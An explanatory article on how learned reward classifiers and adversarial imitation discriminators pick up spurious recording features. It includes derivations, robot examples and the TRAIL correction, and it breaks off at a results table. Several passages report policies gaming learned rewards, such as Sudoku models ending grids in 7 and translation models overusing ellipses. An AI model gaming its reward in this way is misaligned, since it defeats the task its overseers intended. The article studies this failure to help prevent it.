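# How reward classifiers inherit spurious features from imperfect demonstrations and success examples

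## What is a reward classifier, and what is it trained on?

A reward classifier is a model trained on recordings of desired behaviour to score the behaviour of a robot, or of any other agent that learns by trial and error. Its score replaces a reward that an engineer would otherwise write by hand. Most of these classifiers are used for robots that learn from camera images, though researchers have also trained language models against classifiers that distinguish machine-written from human-written text. The recordings always capture other things besides the task, such as the camera position, the lighting, the background and the habits of whoever made them. A classifier can learn to reward those things along with the task, or instead of it.

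Suppose an engineer wants a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. She photographs a few hundred successful insertions in the evening, all under one desk lamp, and failures the next morning in daylight. She trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart, then lets the robot practise, rewarding it whenever the classifier outputs "success". The two sets differ in the position of the card and the colour of the light, and either difference is enough to separate them. If the classifier relies on the light, the robot can get the reward in the evening by holding the card in the air without inserting it.

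The lamp is invented, but the rest of the setup is ordinary practice. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to insert memory cards, solid-state drives and USB plugs. They used one image classifier per task, typically trained on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples. The classifier gave a positive reward when the task was complete and zero otherwise. Its accuracy on evaluation data was generally above 95%, and the robot reached a 100% success rate at inserting memory cards after an hour and a half of training.

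The robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network that turns images and joint readings into movements. One recorded attempt at the task is a rollout. A reward is a number attached to each step of the rollout, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, and the discount γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The function r encodes the task. An error in r is therefore an error in what the robot practises.

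Learning r is useful because people can often recognise a success far more easily than they can write a program to detect it. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists equipment that earlier projects needed for hand-written rewards: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect whether a door was open. Reinforcement learning needs too many attempts for a person to label them all, so a classifier trained on a small labelled set labels the rest. Hand-written rewards are still used when the robot's own position shows whether it has succeeded. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software package for robot learning, used one for inserting a part into a circuit board, because the gripper held the part rigidly and the arm's position showed whether the part was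 in. It used classifiers for routing a cable and for moving loose objects between bins.

### A success classifier, trained once and frozen

The simplest design has two stages. The user first collects states s, usually images, each with a label y that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then adjusts the classifier's output p, its estimate of the probability of success, to lower the cross-entropy loss

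−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ],

summed over all the examples. This loss is small when p is near 1 on successes and near 0 on failures. In the second stage the classifier stays fixed, and the policy trains on

r(s) = log p(success | s).

This reward is never positive. It is about −0.01 when p is 0.99, −0.69 when p is 0.5 and −4.6 when p is 0.01. Singh and colleagues note that the logarithm often rises smoothly as the robot nears the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before its first success. Others use a threshold instead. *PAKT* (2026), which covers peg insertion, memory-card insertion and two assembly tasks, gives a reward of 1 when p exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. It uses a separate classifier for each task because success looks so different across them.

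Freezing the classifier has a known drawback. During training, the policy can reach states unlike any in the labelled set, where the classifier's output may be wrongly high, and reinforcement learning will then push the policy towards those states. According to Singh and colleagues, only negative examples that cover the whole state space would prevent this. The lamp causes a different problem, because the evening light is well represented in the training photographs.

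### A discriminator, retrained against the policy

The second design does away with labelled failures. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, considered a learner that has recordings of an expert and nothing else: no reward signal, and no chance to ask the expert for more. Their method, known as GAIL, trains a discriminator D to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the policy's, while the policy trains to make the two inseparable. If D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, the objective is

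min over π, max over D: E_expert[ log D(s, a) ] + E_π[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ],

together with a term that favours varied actions by the policy π. (Some accounts, among them the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), let D stand for the probability that the pair came from the policy, which swaps D and 1 − D.)

Training alternates. The current policy produces rollouts, the discriminator takes a step towards separating them from the expert's recordings, and the policy takes a step of reinforcement learning on the reward

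−log(1 − D(s, a)).

If the discriminator assigns a pair to the expert with probability 0.9, the pair receives a reward of about 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, the reward is about 0.1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that if the process reaches equilibrium, this probability is 0.5 for every pair. Every pair then receives the same reward, about 0.69.

This objective doesn't measure task success. Ho and Ermon proved that, without any restriction on the learned cost (the negative of a reward), the resulting policy matches the expert's whole distribution of states and actions. They noted that exact matching would be useless in practice, because a finite set of recordings leaves out most of what the expert might have done, and the policy would have to avoid all of it. GAIL therefore relaxes the match, but its target is still the expert's recorded behaviour, including any part that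 doesn't help with the task.

VICE (variational inverse control with events), which *SERL* includes, is a hybrid of the two designs and needs only images of success from the user. The classifier is trained with those images as positive examples and every state the policy visits as a negative example, and it is updated after each round. The policy can then gain less reward from a strange state that happens to score well, because that state soon enters the training set as a negative example.

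### A vision-language model trained on many robots

Training a separate classifier for each task becomes impractical with hundreds of tasks, so the third design trains one large model for all of them. It starts from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text together, and continues training it on recordings from many robots. The input is a written instruction and a video of the attempt, and the output is a probability of success, an estimate of progress from 0 to 1, or a grade. One such model, *Robometer* (2026), outputs progress, success, and a preference between two rollouts. Its training set contains more than a million trajectories, including failed and clumsy ones, from 21 robot platforms. RoboReward, another such model, grades an attempt from 1 to 5.

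The field has grown quickly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods and sorts them into five families by what their output indicates.

| Family | Question | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | 12 |
| Absolute Progress | How far along is it? | 29 |
| Relative | Which of these is better? | 23 |
| Temporal Value | Which stage is it at, and how well is it going? | 26 |
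| Hybrid | Several of the above | 24 |

The count covers only methods that use CLIP (an early model linking images and text) or a later foundation model, so it excludes small per-task classifiers and GAIL. Many of the 114 are not strictly classifiers. A progress model, for example, estimates a quantity, but it also learns its standard from recordings. Liang and colleagues point out that the large robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which give little information about where acceptable behaviour stops. Many progress models are also trained on labels based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a successful video counts as half done. In the survey's tests of 27 evaluators, step-by-step scores followed the course of an execution more closely than the state of the task.

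### When the reward also ends the episode

In many systems, the output that determines the robot's reward also determines when the episode ends. *Robometer* uses a reinforcement learning reward equal to the predicted progress minus 1, so the reward for an ordinary step is never above zero. When the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, the 1 is not subtracted for that step and the episode ends. An episode without a detected success runs to its limit of 240 steps.

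A robot whose predicted progress stays at 0.5 gets a total reward of −120 if it runs to the limit, but about −19 if a false success stops it at step 40. The error raises the total by about 100, mostly because the robot avoids the remaining penalties. It also ends the recording early, so if a card falls out of its slot a second later, the data won't show it. The gain from stopping early depends on the sign of the reward. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so stopping early lowers the total.

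False successes of this kind can be common. *CriticHack* (2026) applied the recipe to 4,464 simulated episodes of a drawer task. The success signal passed its threshold in 73.4% of true successes, 89.4% of episodes in which the robot handled the wrong object, and 1.6% of other failures. (The simulator ran every episode to the end and applied the stop only when adding up the reward.) An artifact in the training data is only one possible reason the model accepted the wrong object, and the cause can't be determined from these figures. *Robometer* describes a similar fault in RoboReward, which often gave its top grade, and so ended the episode, when the robot manipulated something other than the target bowl in a cluttered scene.

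### Reference data, artifacts and spurious features

A reward's reference data are the demonstrations or examples of success from which it is learned. An artifact is a property of those recordings, or of the way people made them, that is not part of the intended task. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine whether the task is done.

The engineer's lamp would be an artifact either way, but it is a spurious feature only because it lit the successes and not the failures. If she had photographed both sets under it, the light would have carried no information about the label. Because she didn't, a classifier that measured only the colour of the light would score 100% on her photographs, including any she held back for testing.

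An artifact need not be visible in any single image. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, show that examples of success do not by themselves fix the probability that a state solves the task. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | s) = p_U(s | success) · p_U(success) / p_U(s),

where p_U describes the states that the user visited. The success examples supply the first factor. Nobody recorded the denominator, so methods commonly substitute the states in the robot's own data. Now let a person collect examples of a tidy room, and let her usually put things on the shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. If eye-level states make up 80% of her examples and 10% of the robot's data, and floor-level states make up the other 20% and 90%, the formula rates the high shelf 36 times as likely to count as success. (The percentages are invented;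 the shelves are the paper's own example.) Both shelves were equally good. The person's reach has become the robot's preference.

The artifacts that matter most here are viewpoint, recording quality, demonstrator style and suboptimal actions. Even large models are sensitive to viewpoint. Liang and colleagues found that swapping the primary camera changed the predicted direction of progress more often than rerunning the model on the same input did. A classifier can learn recording quality if, for example, the successes come from a sharp new camera and the failures from a compressed archive. Demonstrator style includes pace, and a model that learns the time left to completion from timestamps also learns the demonstrator's speed and pauses. Demonstrations may also contain suboptimal actions. If an operator always hits the rim of the slot before finding it, a GAIL discriminator can learn to reward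 hitting the rim.

These errors differ from random label noise. If an annotator mislabels one photograph in ten at random, the errors have no common cause for a policy to exploit, and with enough data they tend to average out. Random errors in a trained detector can also be mild. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested a system in which one model issues commands and a success detector decides when each is complete. Random errors at a rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false successes did severe damage, probably because the system moved on too early, while missed successes did moderate damage. But the errors in that test were independent from one moment to the next, so a later check could correct a missed success. The paper warns that a real detector may repeat its error over many consecutive states. An error caused by an artifact recurs whenever the artifact is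 present, and if the policy can produce the artifact, reinforcement learning will push it to do so.

A wrong task definition is another kind of fault. If the engineer had labelled every card that touched the slot as a success, even a perfect classifier would reward half-finished insertions, and she would have to change the labels. In the lamp case every label is correct, so she needs different photographs, showing failures under the lamp and finished insertions in daylight.

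## Why does a classifier learn the recording conditions instead of the task?

The engineer's classifier is working as trained when it relies on the lamp. Using any difference that separates her two sets of photographs lowers its training loss, whether or not the difference concerns the task. A few lines of algebra show how much weight an ideal classifier gives each difference.

### The ideal discriminator

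GAIL borrowed its discriminator from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced these networks and derived the best possible discriminator. Let p_E(x) be the density of the demonstrator's data at x, which measures how common recordings like x are in that data, and let p_A(x) be the density of the policy's data. At each x, the output D contributes

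p_E(x) log D + p_A(x) log(1 − D)

to the objective. This expression is largest when

D(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_A(x)).

If recordings like x are three times as common among the demonstrations as among the policy's attempts, D is 0.75. A success classifier frozen after training follows the same formula, with the labelled failures in place of the policy's data, because its cross-entropy loss is the same expression with the sign reversed. This formula applies when the two sets are the same size. With the 200 positives and 1,000 negatives that Luo and colleagues typically used, the odds the classifier assigns to success would be one fifth as high.

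The odds D/(1 − D) equal p_E/p_A, a density ratio that contains no term for the task. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) points out that the logarithm of this ratio is the raw number an optimal discriminator produces before converting it to a probability.

Now split x into task features t, such as the position of the card, and recording features c, such as the camera or the light. Suppose the two are independent within each set, so that among the successes the camera carries no information about the card, and likewise among the failures. The densities then multiply, and the log-odds become a sum:

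log [D / (1 − D)] = log [p_E(t) / p_A(t)] + log [p_E(c) / p_A(c)].

The sum, which is derived from the formula for D rather than from an experiment, has a task term and a recording term. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) similarly divides the discriminator's input into causal and spurious features, but keeps both in one joint density. If t and c are not independent, the sum still has a recording term, but that term is more complicated because it compares how common a camera is among recordings in the same task state.

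### Two cameras

An example with invented frequencies shows how much the recording term can matter. Suppose there are equally many positives and negatives, and the visible cue for success, a card flush with its slot, appears in 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. The cue is imperfect because the gripper sometimes hides a seated card and a loose card sometimes looks flush. Camera A filmed 99% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and camera B filmed the rest. The cue multiplies the odds that an example is positive by 9, and its absence divides them by 9. Camera A multiplies the odds by 9.9, and camera B divides them by 90.

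| Recording | Odds | Probability of success | Probability if both sets have the same camera mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present, camera A | 89.1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Cue absent, camera A | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Cue present, camera B | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Cue absent, camera B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

A failure on camera A scores 0.52 and a success on camera B scores 0.09. If the robot's software counts every score above 0.5 as a success, the result depends only on the camera.

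As with the lamp, testing on held-out recordings would not reveal the problem, because this classifier would be right on 94.5% of them. A classifier that used only the cue would be right on 90%, so an engineer choosing by accuracy would pick the wrong one.

The last column shows what happens if she films the negatives with the same camera mix as the positives, 99% on camera A. The recording ratio is then 1 for both cameras, its logarithm is 0, and only the cue counts. The mix doesn't have to be varied or balanced, only equal in the two sets. Measured accuracy falls from 94.5% to 90%, and the reward is better. (A real network would see few examples from camera B and might handle them badly for that reason alone.)

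### What remains when the policy improves

These numbers stay fixed for a frozen classifier but change for a discriminator that keeps training against the policy. Suppose the demonstrations have the same frequencies as the positives above, and the policy learns to seat the card while its recordings keep the same camera mix as the negatives.

| Share of the policy's recordings with the cue | Log-odds gained by showing the cue | Log-odds gained by being on camera A |
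|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.39 | 6.79 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 6.79 |
| 90% | 0 | 6.79 |

In the last row, the policy shows the cue as often as the demonstrator, and the task term is zero. Without the camera difference, this would be GAIL's equilibrium, where D is 0.5 everywhere. But D is still 0.01 for a recording on camera B, however good the policy is.

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes the same process, in which the task features become less predictive as the agent improves and the discriminator has to rely more on spurious ones. In the ideal case of the algebra, though, the recording term dominates without growing, because the task term disappears.

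Żołna and colleagues also measured how much a policy can learn when the discriminator perfectly separates demonstrations from the agent's own behavior. They replaced the discriminator with an oracle that gave a reward of 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every agent frame. On a simulated block-lifting task, agents ended with about half the reward of the paper's corrected method. With two irrelevant blocks added to the scene, they learned almost nothing. Any lifting they did learn was probably due to the demonstrations, which were also included in their training experience.

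### Features the policy can control become goals

How the recording term affects behaviour depends on whether the policy's actions can change c. A robot can change its pose, its speed and the view from a camera on its own wrist. If one of these differs between the demonstrations and other data, the robot can raise its reward by matching the demonstrations. Ovinnikov and Buhmann illustrate this with a classifier that tells cows from camels by the scenery behind them. A camera operator who frames shots to raise that classifier's score may end up pointing the camera at scenery with no animal in it.

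The clearest measurements come from text, where the policy controls its whole output. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to complete Sudoku grids, using a classifier's estimate of validity as the reward. The classifier's training set had 500,000 positives and 500,000 negatives. The positives included 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7, and no other grid in the set ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all 1,000 sampled invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the network's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. When a network was trained only to imitate the positives, including the mislabelled ones, 74.7% of its grids were valid.

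The density ratio explains why so few examples were enough. It depends only on how common a feature is among the positives relative to the negatives. Grids ending in 7 made up 0.1% of the positives and none of the negatives, so their ratio has no upper limit even though they were rare in the training set.

A classifier can also learn a spurious feature from correctly labelled examples. In another of the paper's Sudoku experiments, the labels were right, but 99.9% of the invalid grids repeated a number in the bottom row, which a valid grid never does. The absence of a repeat was therefore 1,000 times as common among the positives as among the negatives, which alone implies a 0.999 probability that a grid without one is valid. The trained classifier gave invalid grids without a repeat an average probability of 0.983. During the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning, 92.8% of the grids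 that avoided a repeat were wrong.

Pang and colleagues found the same pattern in real translation data. Human experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses in a set of Chinese-to-English translations as error-free. A translation model trained against a classifier built on those marks came to use ellipses in more than three quarters of its translations. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained without reinforcement learning.

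All these classifiers were frozen, so nothing limited the policy's incentive to produce the artifact. If the discriminator is retrained, as in GAIL, the recording ratio falls to 1 once the policy shows the feature as often as the demonstrator does, and the incentive disappears. In the ideal case, GAIL therefore copies a controllable artifact at the demonstrator's rate, while a frozen classifier can lead the policy to produce an artifact in 85% of its output when only 0.1% of the examples contain it.

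### Features it cannot control distort the signal

A robot usually can't change the room's lighting or the position of a fixed camera. Żołna and colleagues suggest that this makes spurious features a more serious problem in robotics than in image generation, where the generating network controls every pixel the discriminator receives. The policy can't earn more reward by changing such features, but they can still weaken the reward for doing the task.

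How much it does so depends on the formula that turns D into a reward. Write ρ for the whole density ratio, which is the task ratio times the recording ratio. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), then equals

log(1 + task ratio × recording ratio).

Suppose the robot finds a better action that raises the task ratio from 1 to 9. At a recording ratio of 1, the reward rises from log 2 to log 10, a gain of 1.61. At a recording ratio of 0.01, it rises from log 1.01 to log 1.09, a gain of 0.08. The action is just as good in both cases, but the gain is a twentieth as large under the unfavourable camera. Rescaling the rewards would enlarge the smaller gain, but also the discriminator's errors.

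*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) compares this formula with several alternatives. AIRL, a close relative of GAIL, uses the log-odds directly. FAIRL (introduced by Ghasemipour et al.) multiplies the log-odds by −ρ. A language model found the paper's own formula, DAIL, by repeatedly combining and altering the older ones. DAIL is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. The same improvement, from a task ratio of 1 to 9, changes the reward under each formula as follows.

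| Reward | Recording ratio 0.01 | Recording ratio 1 | Recording ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1 + ρ), as in GAIL | 0.08 | 1.61 | 2.19 |
| log D, a common variant | 2.12 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| log ρ, as in AIRL | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| −ρ log ρ, as in FAIRL | 0.17 | −19.8 | −5,662 |
| S-shaped, as in DAIL | 0.0007 | 0.64 | 0.009 |

These values follow from the formulas alone and assume an ideal discriminator. FAIRL's reward peaks at a ratio of about 0.37 and falls at higher ratios, so a change of camera can turn a reward for the better action into a penalty. DAIL's reward changes only in a narrow band around a ratio of 1. Chirra and colleagues found that DAIL did better overall than the older formulas in their tests. They attribute this partly to its near-zero reward for clearly bad behaviour. The demonstrations in those tests came from the same simulators as the policy's attempts, so recording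 conditions probably differed little. If a camera made everything look unlike the demonstrations, DAIL would also give near-zero reward to good behaviour.

### When the recording term is only a constant

Only the log-odds reward gives the same 2.20 in every column. The recording term is added to it and doesn't multiply anything, so the total over an episode of H steps is

Σ γ^t log(task ratio at step t) + log(recording ratio) × (1 − γ^H) / (1 − γ).

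The policy can't change the second part, so the best policy is the same with or without it. This assumes that every episode has the same length H and that the starting state fixes the recording condition for the whole episode. The constant may differ between starting states, because the robot doesn't choose where it starts. This variation still adds noise to learning, since an episode on camera A scores 6.79 higher at every step than an identical one on camera B. If the robot can carry the card from a shaded part of the bench into a bright one, the light is no longer a constant, and the robot is rewarded for moving the card into it.

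If the policy can instead end an episode early, the camera affects when it should stop, for reasons unrelated to the memory card. Camera B contributes −4.50 per step, so stopping at step 50 instead of step 100 raises the undiscounted return by 225. Camera A contributes +2.29 per step, which rewards delay.

Such incentives are strong even in experiments without any recording artifact. In simulated locomotion tasks, where Chirra and colleagues fixed episodes at 1,000 steps, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL. In small versions of Atari games, where episode length could vary, AIRL did poorly, probably because its rewards were mostly negative and encouraged agents to end the game. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that in some environments even a constant reward can outperform a learned one, only because of its sign.

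GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent can also get more reward by taking a detour than by following the expert's route. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an expert who moves from one state to a second and then to the goal. The agent can step back from the second state to the first and then repeat the expert's route. The step back brings no reward, but the agent collects the reward for the first move twice. With an ideal discriminator and a discount of 0.99, the agent's total reward is 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert.

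Sources differ on whether the log-odds reward avoids this bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that rewards able to take either sign are unbiased. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that the discriminator easily recognises the untrained policy early in training, so the log-odds are mostly negative and agents learn to finish early. The Atari results fit Kostrikov and colleagues' account. A reward that can take either sign may still take one sign most of the time, and a recording artifact can cause this throughout training.

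Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn the reward for the state after the episode ends, a reward that other methods implicitly set to zero. This would probably not cancel the part of the reward that comes from recording conditions. They represent that state with a single marker and set every other input to zero, so the discriminator has no camera or lighting information to compare.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

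The recording ratio describes how people collected the data. If the engineer took a hundred times as many photographs in the same evening and morning sessions, she would estimate the ratio more precisely, but it would not move towards 1.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) make this argument about robot policies, where the same kind of correlation arises, in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many separately recorded datasets. Three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel but went for a Coke can instead. Picking up the can was a task from a different dataset in the collection, so the policies were apparently responding to the look of the scene and ignoring the instruction.

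The paper's model assumes that task features u and recording features v are independent within each dataset, as in the derivation above. Mixing the datasets creates the correlation. For two equally weighted datasets that share no tasks and no recording conditions, the normalised mutual information (a measure of how well one feature predicts the other, from 0 to 1) is

4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of tasks and conditions within both datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. The number of episodes doesn't appear in the formula.

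A reward classifier's positives and negatives can be treated as two such datasets, but the formula then overstates the benefit of variety. Adding viewpoints lowers the measure by raising the total entropy in its denominator, but the mutual information stays at 1 bit because each viewpoint still belongs to only one dataset and identifies it. A classifier given four viewpoints for successes and four different ones for failures could separate them perfectly by viewpoint. Only overlap between the two sets of viewpoints prevents this. Xing and colleagues also show that their upper bound on the correlation falls as the datasets share more tasks and conditions. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, likewise state that more data reduces shortcut learning only when it adds the relevant variation.

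### Where real networks depart from the ideal

The formula for D assumes that both densities are known. In practice, the discriminator is trained on a finite set of images, and hardly any two are identical. Each demonstration frame in the training set appears once among the demonstrations and never among the policy's frames, so a large enough network can output 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every policy frame. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) shows how to build such a network with one hidden layer, by storing every training example in its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that training the discriminator to completion on finite data would lead to overfitting, which is one reason adversarial methods update it only a little at a time.

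A classifier can learn a spurious feature by memorising its training examples, even when the recording process introduced none. In Żołna and colleagues' version of the lifting task with two irrelevant blocks, the robot looked the same in the demonstrations and in the agent's attempts. The discriminator nevertheless memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. Its output approached 1 on those demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on 25 others that it had not trained on, so it classed new demonstrations as the agent's work. More demonstrations should help, because no particular arrangement of blocks would then identify the expert.

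General methods against overfitting also target memorisation. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a study of more than 500,000 trained agents, found that dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning, often did as well as penalties designed for adversarial training. None of these methods changes the recording ratio. Żołna and colleagues argue that such methods can't stop a discriminator from using visual features that differ systematically between the two sets, and that strong regularisation makes the problem worse when the spurious feature is easier to learn. Regularisation also can't simply hide the positions of the blocks, because the discriminator needs the position of the block that the robot should lift.

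Networks also differ in how much they rely on a correlation in their training data. Gerigk and colleagues trained several robot policies on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. After the swap, the small model SmolVLA never performed the task it had seen from that viewpoint in training in place of the instructed one. A version with PaliGemma as its pretrained vision-language network often did. Neither the size of that network nor its general benchmark performance predicted which policies would be affected. They tested policies, not reward models, but if reward models vary as much, an engineer can't tell from the recordings alone how strongly her classifier will depend on the lamp.

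## What happens when the scene or the robot's appearance gives the demonstrations away?

Researchers can measure how strongly a discriminator depends on an irrelevant feature by adding that feature to a task the robot can already learn. Żołna and colleagues did this at DeepMind with a robot arm that had to lift a red cube. In a second version of the task, they added two irrelevant blocks to the table, one green and one blue. They released the paper in 2019 and presented a revised version at the 2020 Conference on Robot Learning. Their study is still the most detailed controlled experiment on the problem.

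The study used two simulated robot arms, a Kinova Jaco and a Sawyer. For each task, human operators recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a 3D motion controller. The discriminator received camera images but no actions, so it could not identify the demonstrations directly from the operators' commands. In evaluation, the simulator gave one point for each step at which the task was solved, up to a maximum of 200 in a 200-step episode. GAIL and its variants never received these points during training.

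Every method learned to lift the red cube reasonably well when it was the only object on the table, but GAIL failed when the two extra blocks were there. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions and uses no reward, did about as well as before. The demonstrations were evidently still good enough to learn from, so GAIL failed because of its reward.

### Memorised layouts and unfamiliar bodies

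To confirm that the discriminator was relying on memorised starting layouts, Żołna and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from block layouts copied from the demonstrations. The discriminator could then no longer use the layout to tell the agent's episodes from the demonstrations, and the agent recovered much of its lost performance. Evaluation episodes kept their usual random layouts, so the improvement didn't come from an easier test.

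They also measured memorisation directly. They split the demonstrations into two random halves and trained an extra output of the discriminator to predict which half a frame came from. Because the split was random, only details peculiar to individual demonstrations could help with this prediction, not the task or the recording conditions. The extra output used the discriminator's visual features without altering them, so its accuracy showed how much of that detail the features contained. Accuracy was higher without the paper's main correction. No method that performed reasonably brought it down to 50%, because the position of the red cube also helps to identify a demonstration, and the discriminator needs that position for the task.

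The uncorrected discriminator's output on the held-out demonstrations averaged about 0.25, which gives a GAIL reward of 0.29 per step, compared with 0.69 at equilibrium. A policy that lifted the cube exactly as the operators did, but from a new layout, would probably receive the lower reward.

Copying the layouts can't help if the demonstrator's robot looks different. In a harder version of the task, the extra blocks were still present and the arm in the demonstrations had a different body from the agent's, so any frame showing the arm revealed whether it came from a demonstration or from the agent. GAIL never began to learn. It also did worse than the corrected method when the demonstrations merely used an object of a different colour.

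These failures agree with the earlier oracle experiment, in which the agent learned little from a reward that depended only on the source of a frame. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025), a paper on imitation from observation, adds that a different reward formula would not solve the problem. If the discriminator separates the two sets perfectly, its output is nearly the same for every attempt by the agent, so any reward computed from that output is also nearly constant.

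### Training the discriminator to fail on uninformative frames

The correction, called TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), uses frames from the start of each episode, when the cube is still on the table whether a person or a policy controls the arm. A discriminator that can distinguish human episodes from policy episodes on these frames must be using something other than the task. In the earlier algebra, the task term is zero on these frames and only the recording term is left.

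Żołna and colleagues therefore train the discriminator to do no better than chance on them. The procedure has four steps.

1. Put the first 10 frames of every demonstration into one constraining set, and the first 10 frames of every agent episode into another.
2. For each update, draw N ordinary frames from the demonstrations and N from the agent's data, plus N frames from each constraining set.
3. Measure the discriminator's accuracy on the constraining frames, counting an output of 0.5 or more as "demonstration".
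4. Train on the ordinary frames as usual. If the accuracy in step 3 is 50% or higher, also train on the constraining frames with the sign of the loss reversed.

If s_E and s_A are ordinary frames from the expert and the agent, and ŝ_E and ŝ_A are constraining frames, the discriminator maximises

Σ [ log D(s_E) + log(1 − D(s_A)) ] − λ · 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · Σ [ log D(ŝ_E) + log(1 − D(ŝ_A)) ].

The factor 1[accuracy ≥ ½] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

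Suppose the engineer with the memory cards switches to this method, records her demonstrations under the lamp and lets the robot practise in daylight. A discriminator that relies on the light classifies the early frames with 100% accuracy, so the reversed loss applies and pushes it away from using the light. It can still use the sight of a card in its slot, because no card is in a slot during those frames, so the reversed loss never penalises that feature.

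The ordinary batches also contain early frames, and there the usual loss rewards the discriminator for telling them apart. But 10 frames are only 5% of a 200-step episode, so early frames in the constraining batches outnumber those in the ordinary batches by 20 to 1, and the reversed loss outweighs the usual one on those frames.

The reversed loss has to be switched off when the discriminator's accuracy falls below 50%, because an accuracy of zero would be no better than 100%. A discriminator that labels every early demonstration frame as the agent's, and every early agent frame as a demonstration, still separates the two sources perfectly. Without the switch, the reversed loss would keep training the discriminator toward that result.

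The accuracy condition has a gap because it only counts which side of 0.5 each output is on. A discriminator could give nearly all the early demonstration frames 0.99, give the early agent frames 0.51, and still be right about half the time. The reward at 0.99 is more than six times the reward at 0.51. This apparently did not happen with the memorised layouts. After training with the constraint, the average outputs on training and held-out demonstrations were almost identical.

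Using anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames worked well on two tasks, putting an object in a box and stacking a banana, and performance declined gradually beyond 20. The Jaco arm received 20 commands per second, so 20 frames cover one second. Longer stretches presumably begin to include purposeful movement, which the discriminator should be free to use.

The constraining sets can also come from running a random policy in both the demonstrator's setting and the agent's. On the task with the unfamiliar body, random movement and early frames worked equally well, and combining them made no visible difference. Żołna and colleagues kept the early frames because they require no extra recordings and are available even if the demonstrator's setup no longer exists.

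### Ending episodes before successes accumulate

TRAIL's second component keeps the task features informative as the policy improves. It cuts training episodes short, so that few successes appear in the agent's data. The demonstrations still end with the cube in the air, and a raised cube therefore remains a sign of a demonstration. (A different approach, positive-unlabelled learning, treats the agent's data as unlabelled instead of negative.)

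A fixed limit on episode length can work, but the best limit varies between tasks, and results on cube stacking were very sensitive to it. Żołna and colleagues instead used the discriminator's score to decide when to stop. An episode ends when the score has stayed above its median for the episode so far for 10 consecutive steps. If the score is about 0.3 while the arm wanders and rises to 0.6 when the gripper closes on the cube, the episode ends 10 steps after the rise. The rule needs no task reward, but any lasting rise in the score can trigger it, so a discriminator misled by the background could end episodes at the wrong time.

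On the Jaco arm, GAIL with adaptive stopping and no constraint reached human performance at lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube. Stopping according to the simulator's true reward did even better, but a robot that learns from demonstrations alone has no such reward. A comparison agent that learned from the same demonstrations and the true reward could not solve stacking. The paper attributes the difference to the discriminator's denser signal, since its score can rise before the cubes are stacked, while the true reward stays at zero until then.

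### Results by task

The table compares GAIL with the full method, which combines the constraint with adaptive stopping. Both methods trained on augmented images. The two numbers are the best average scores within the first 12 hours of training.

| Task and simulated arm | Irrelevant difference | GAIL | TRAIL |
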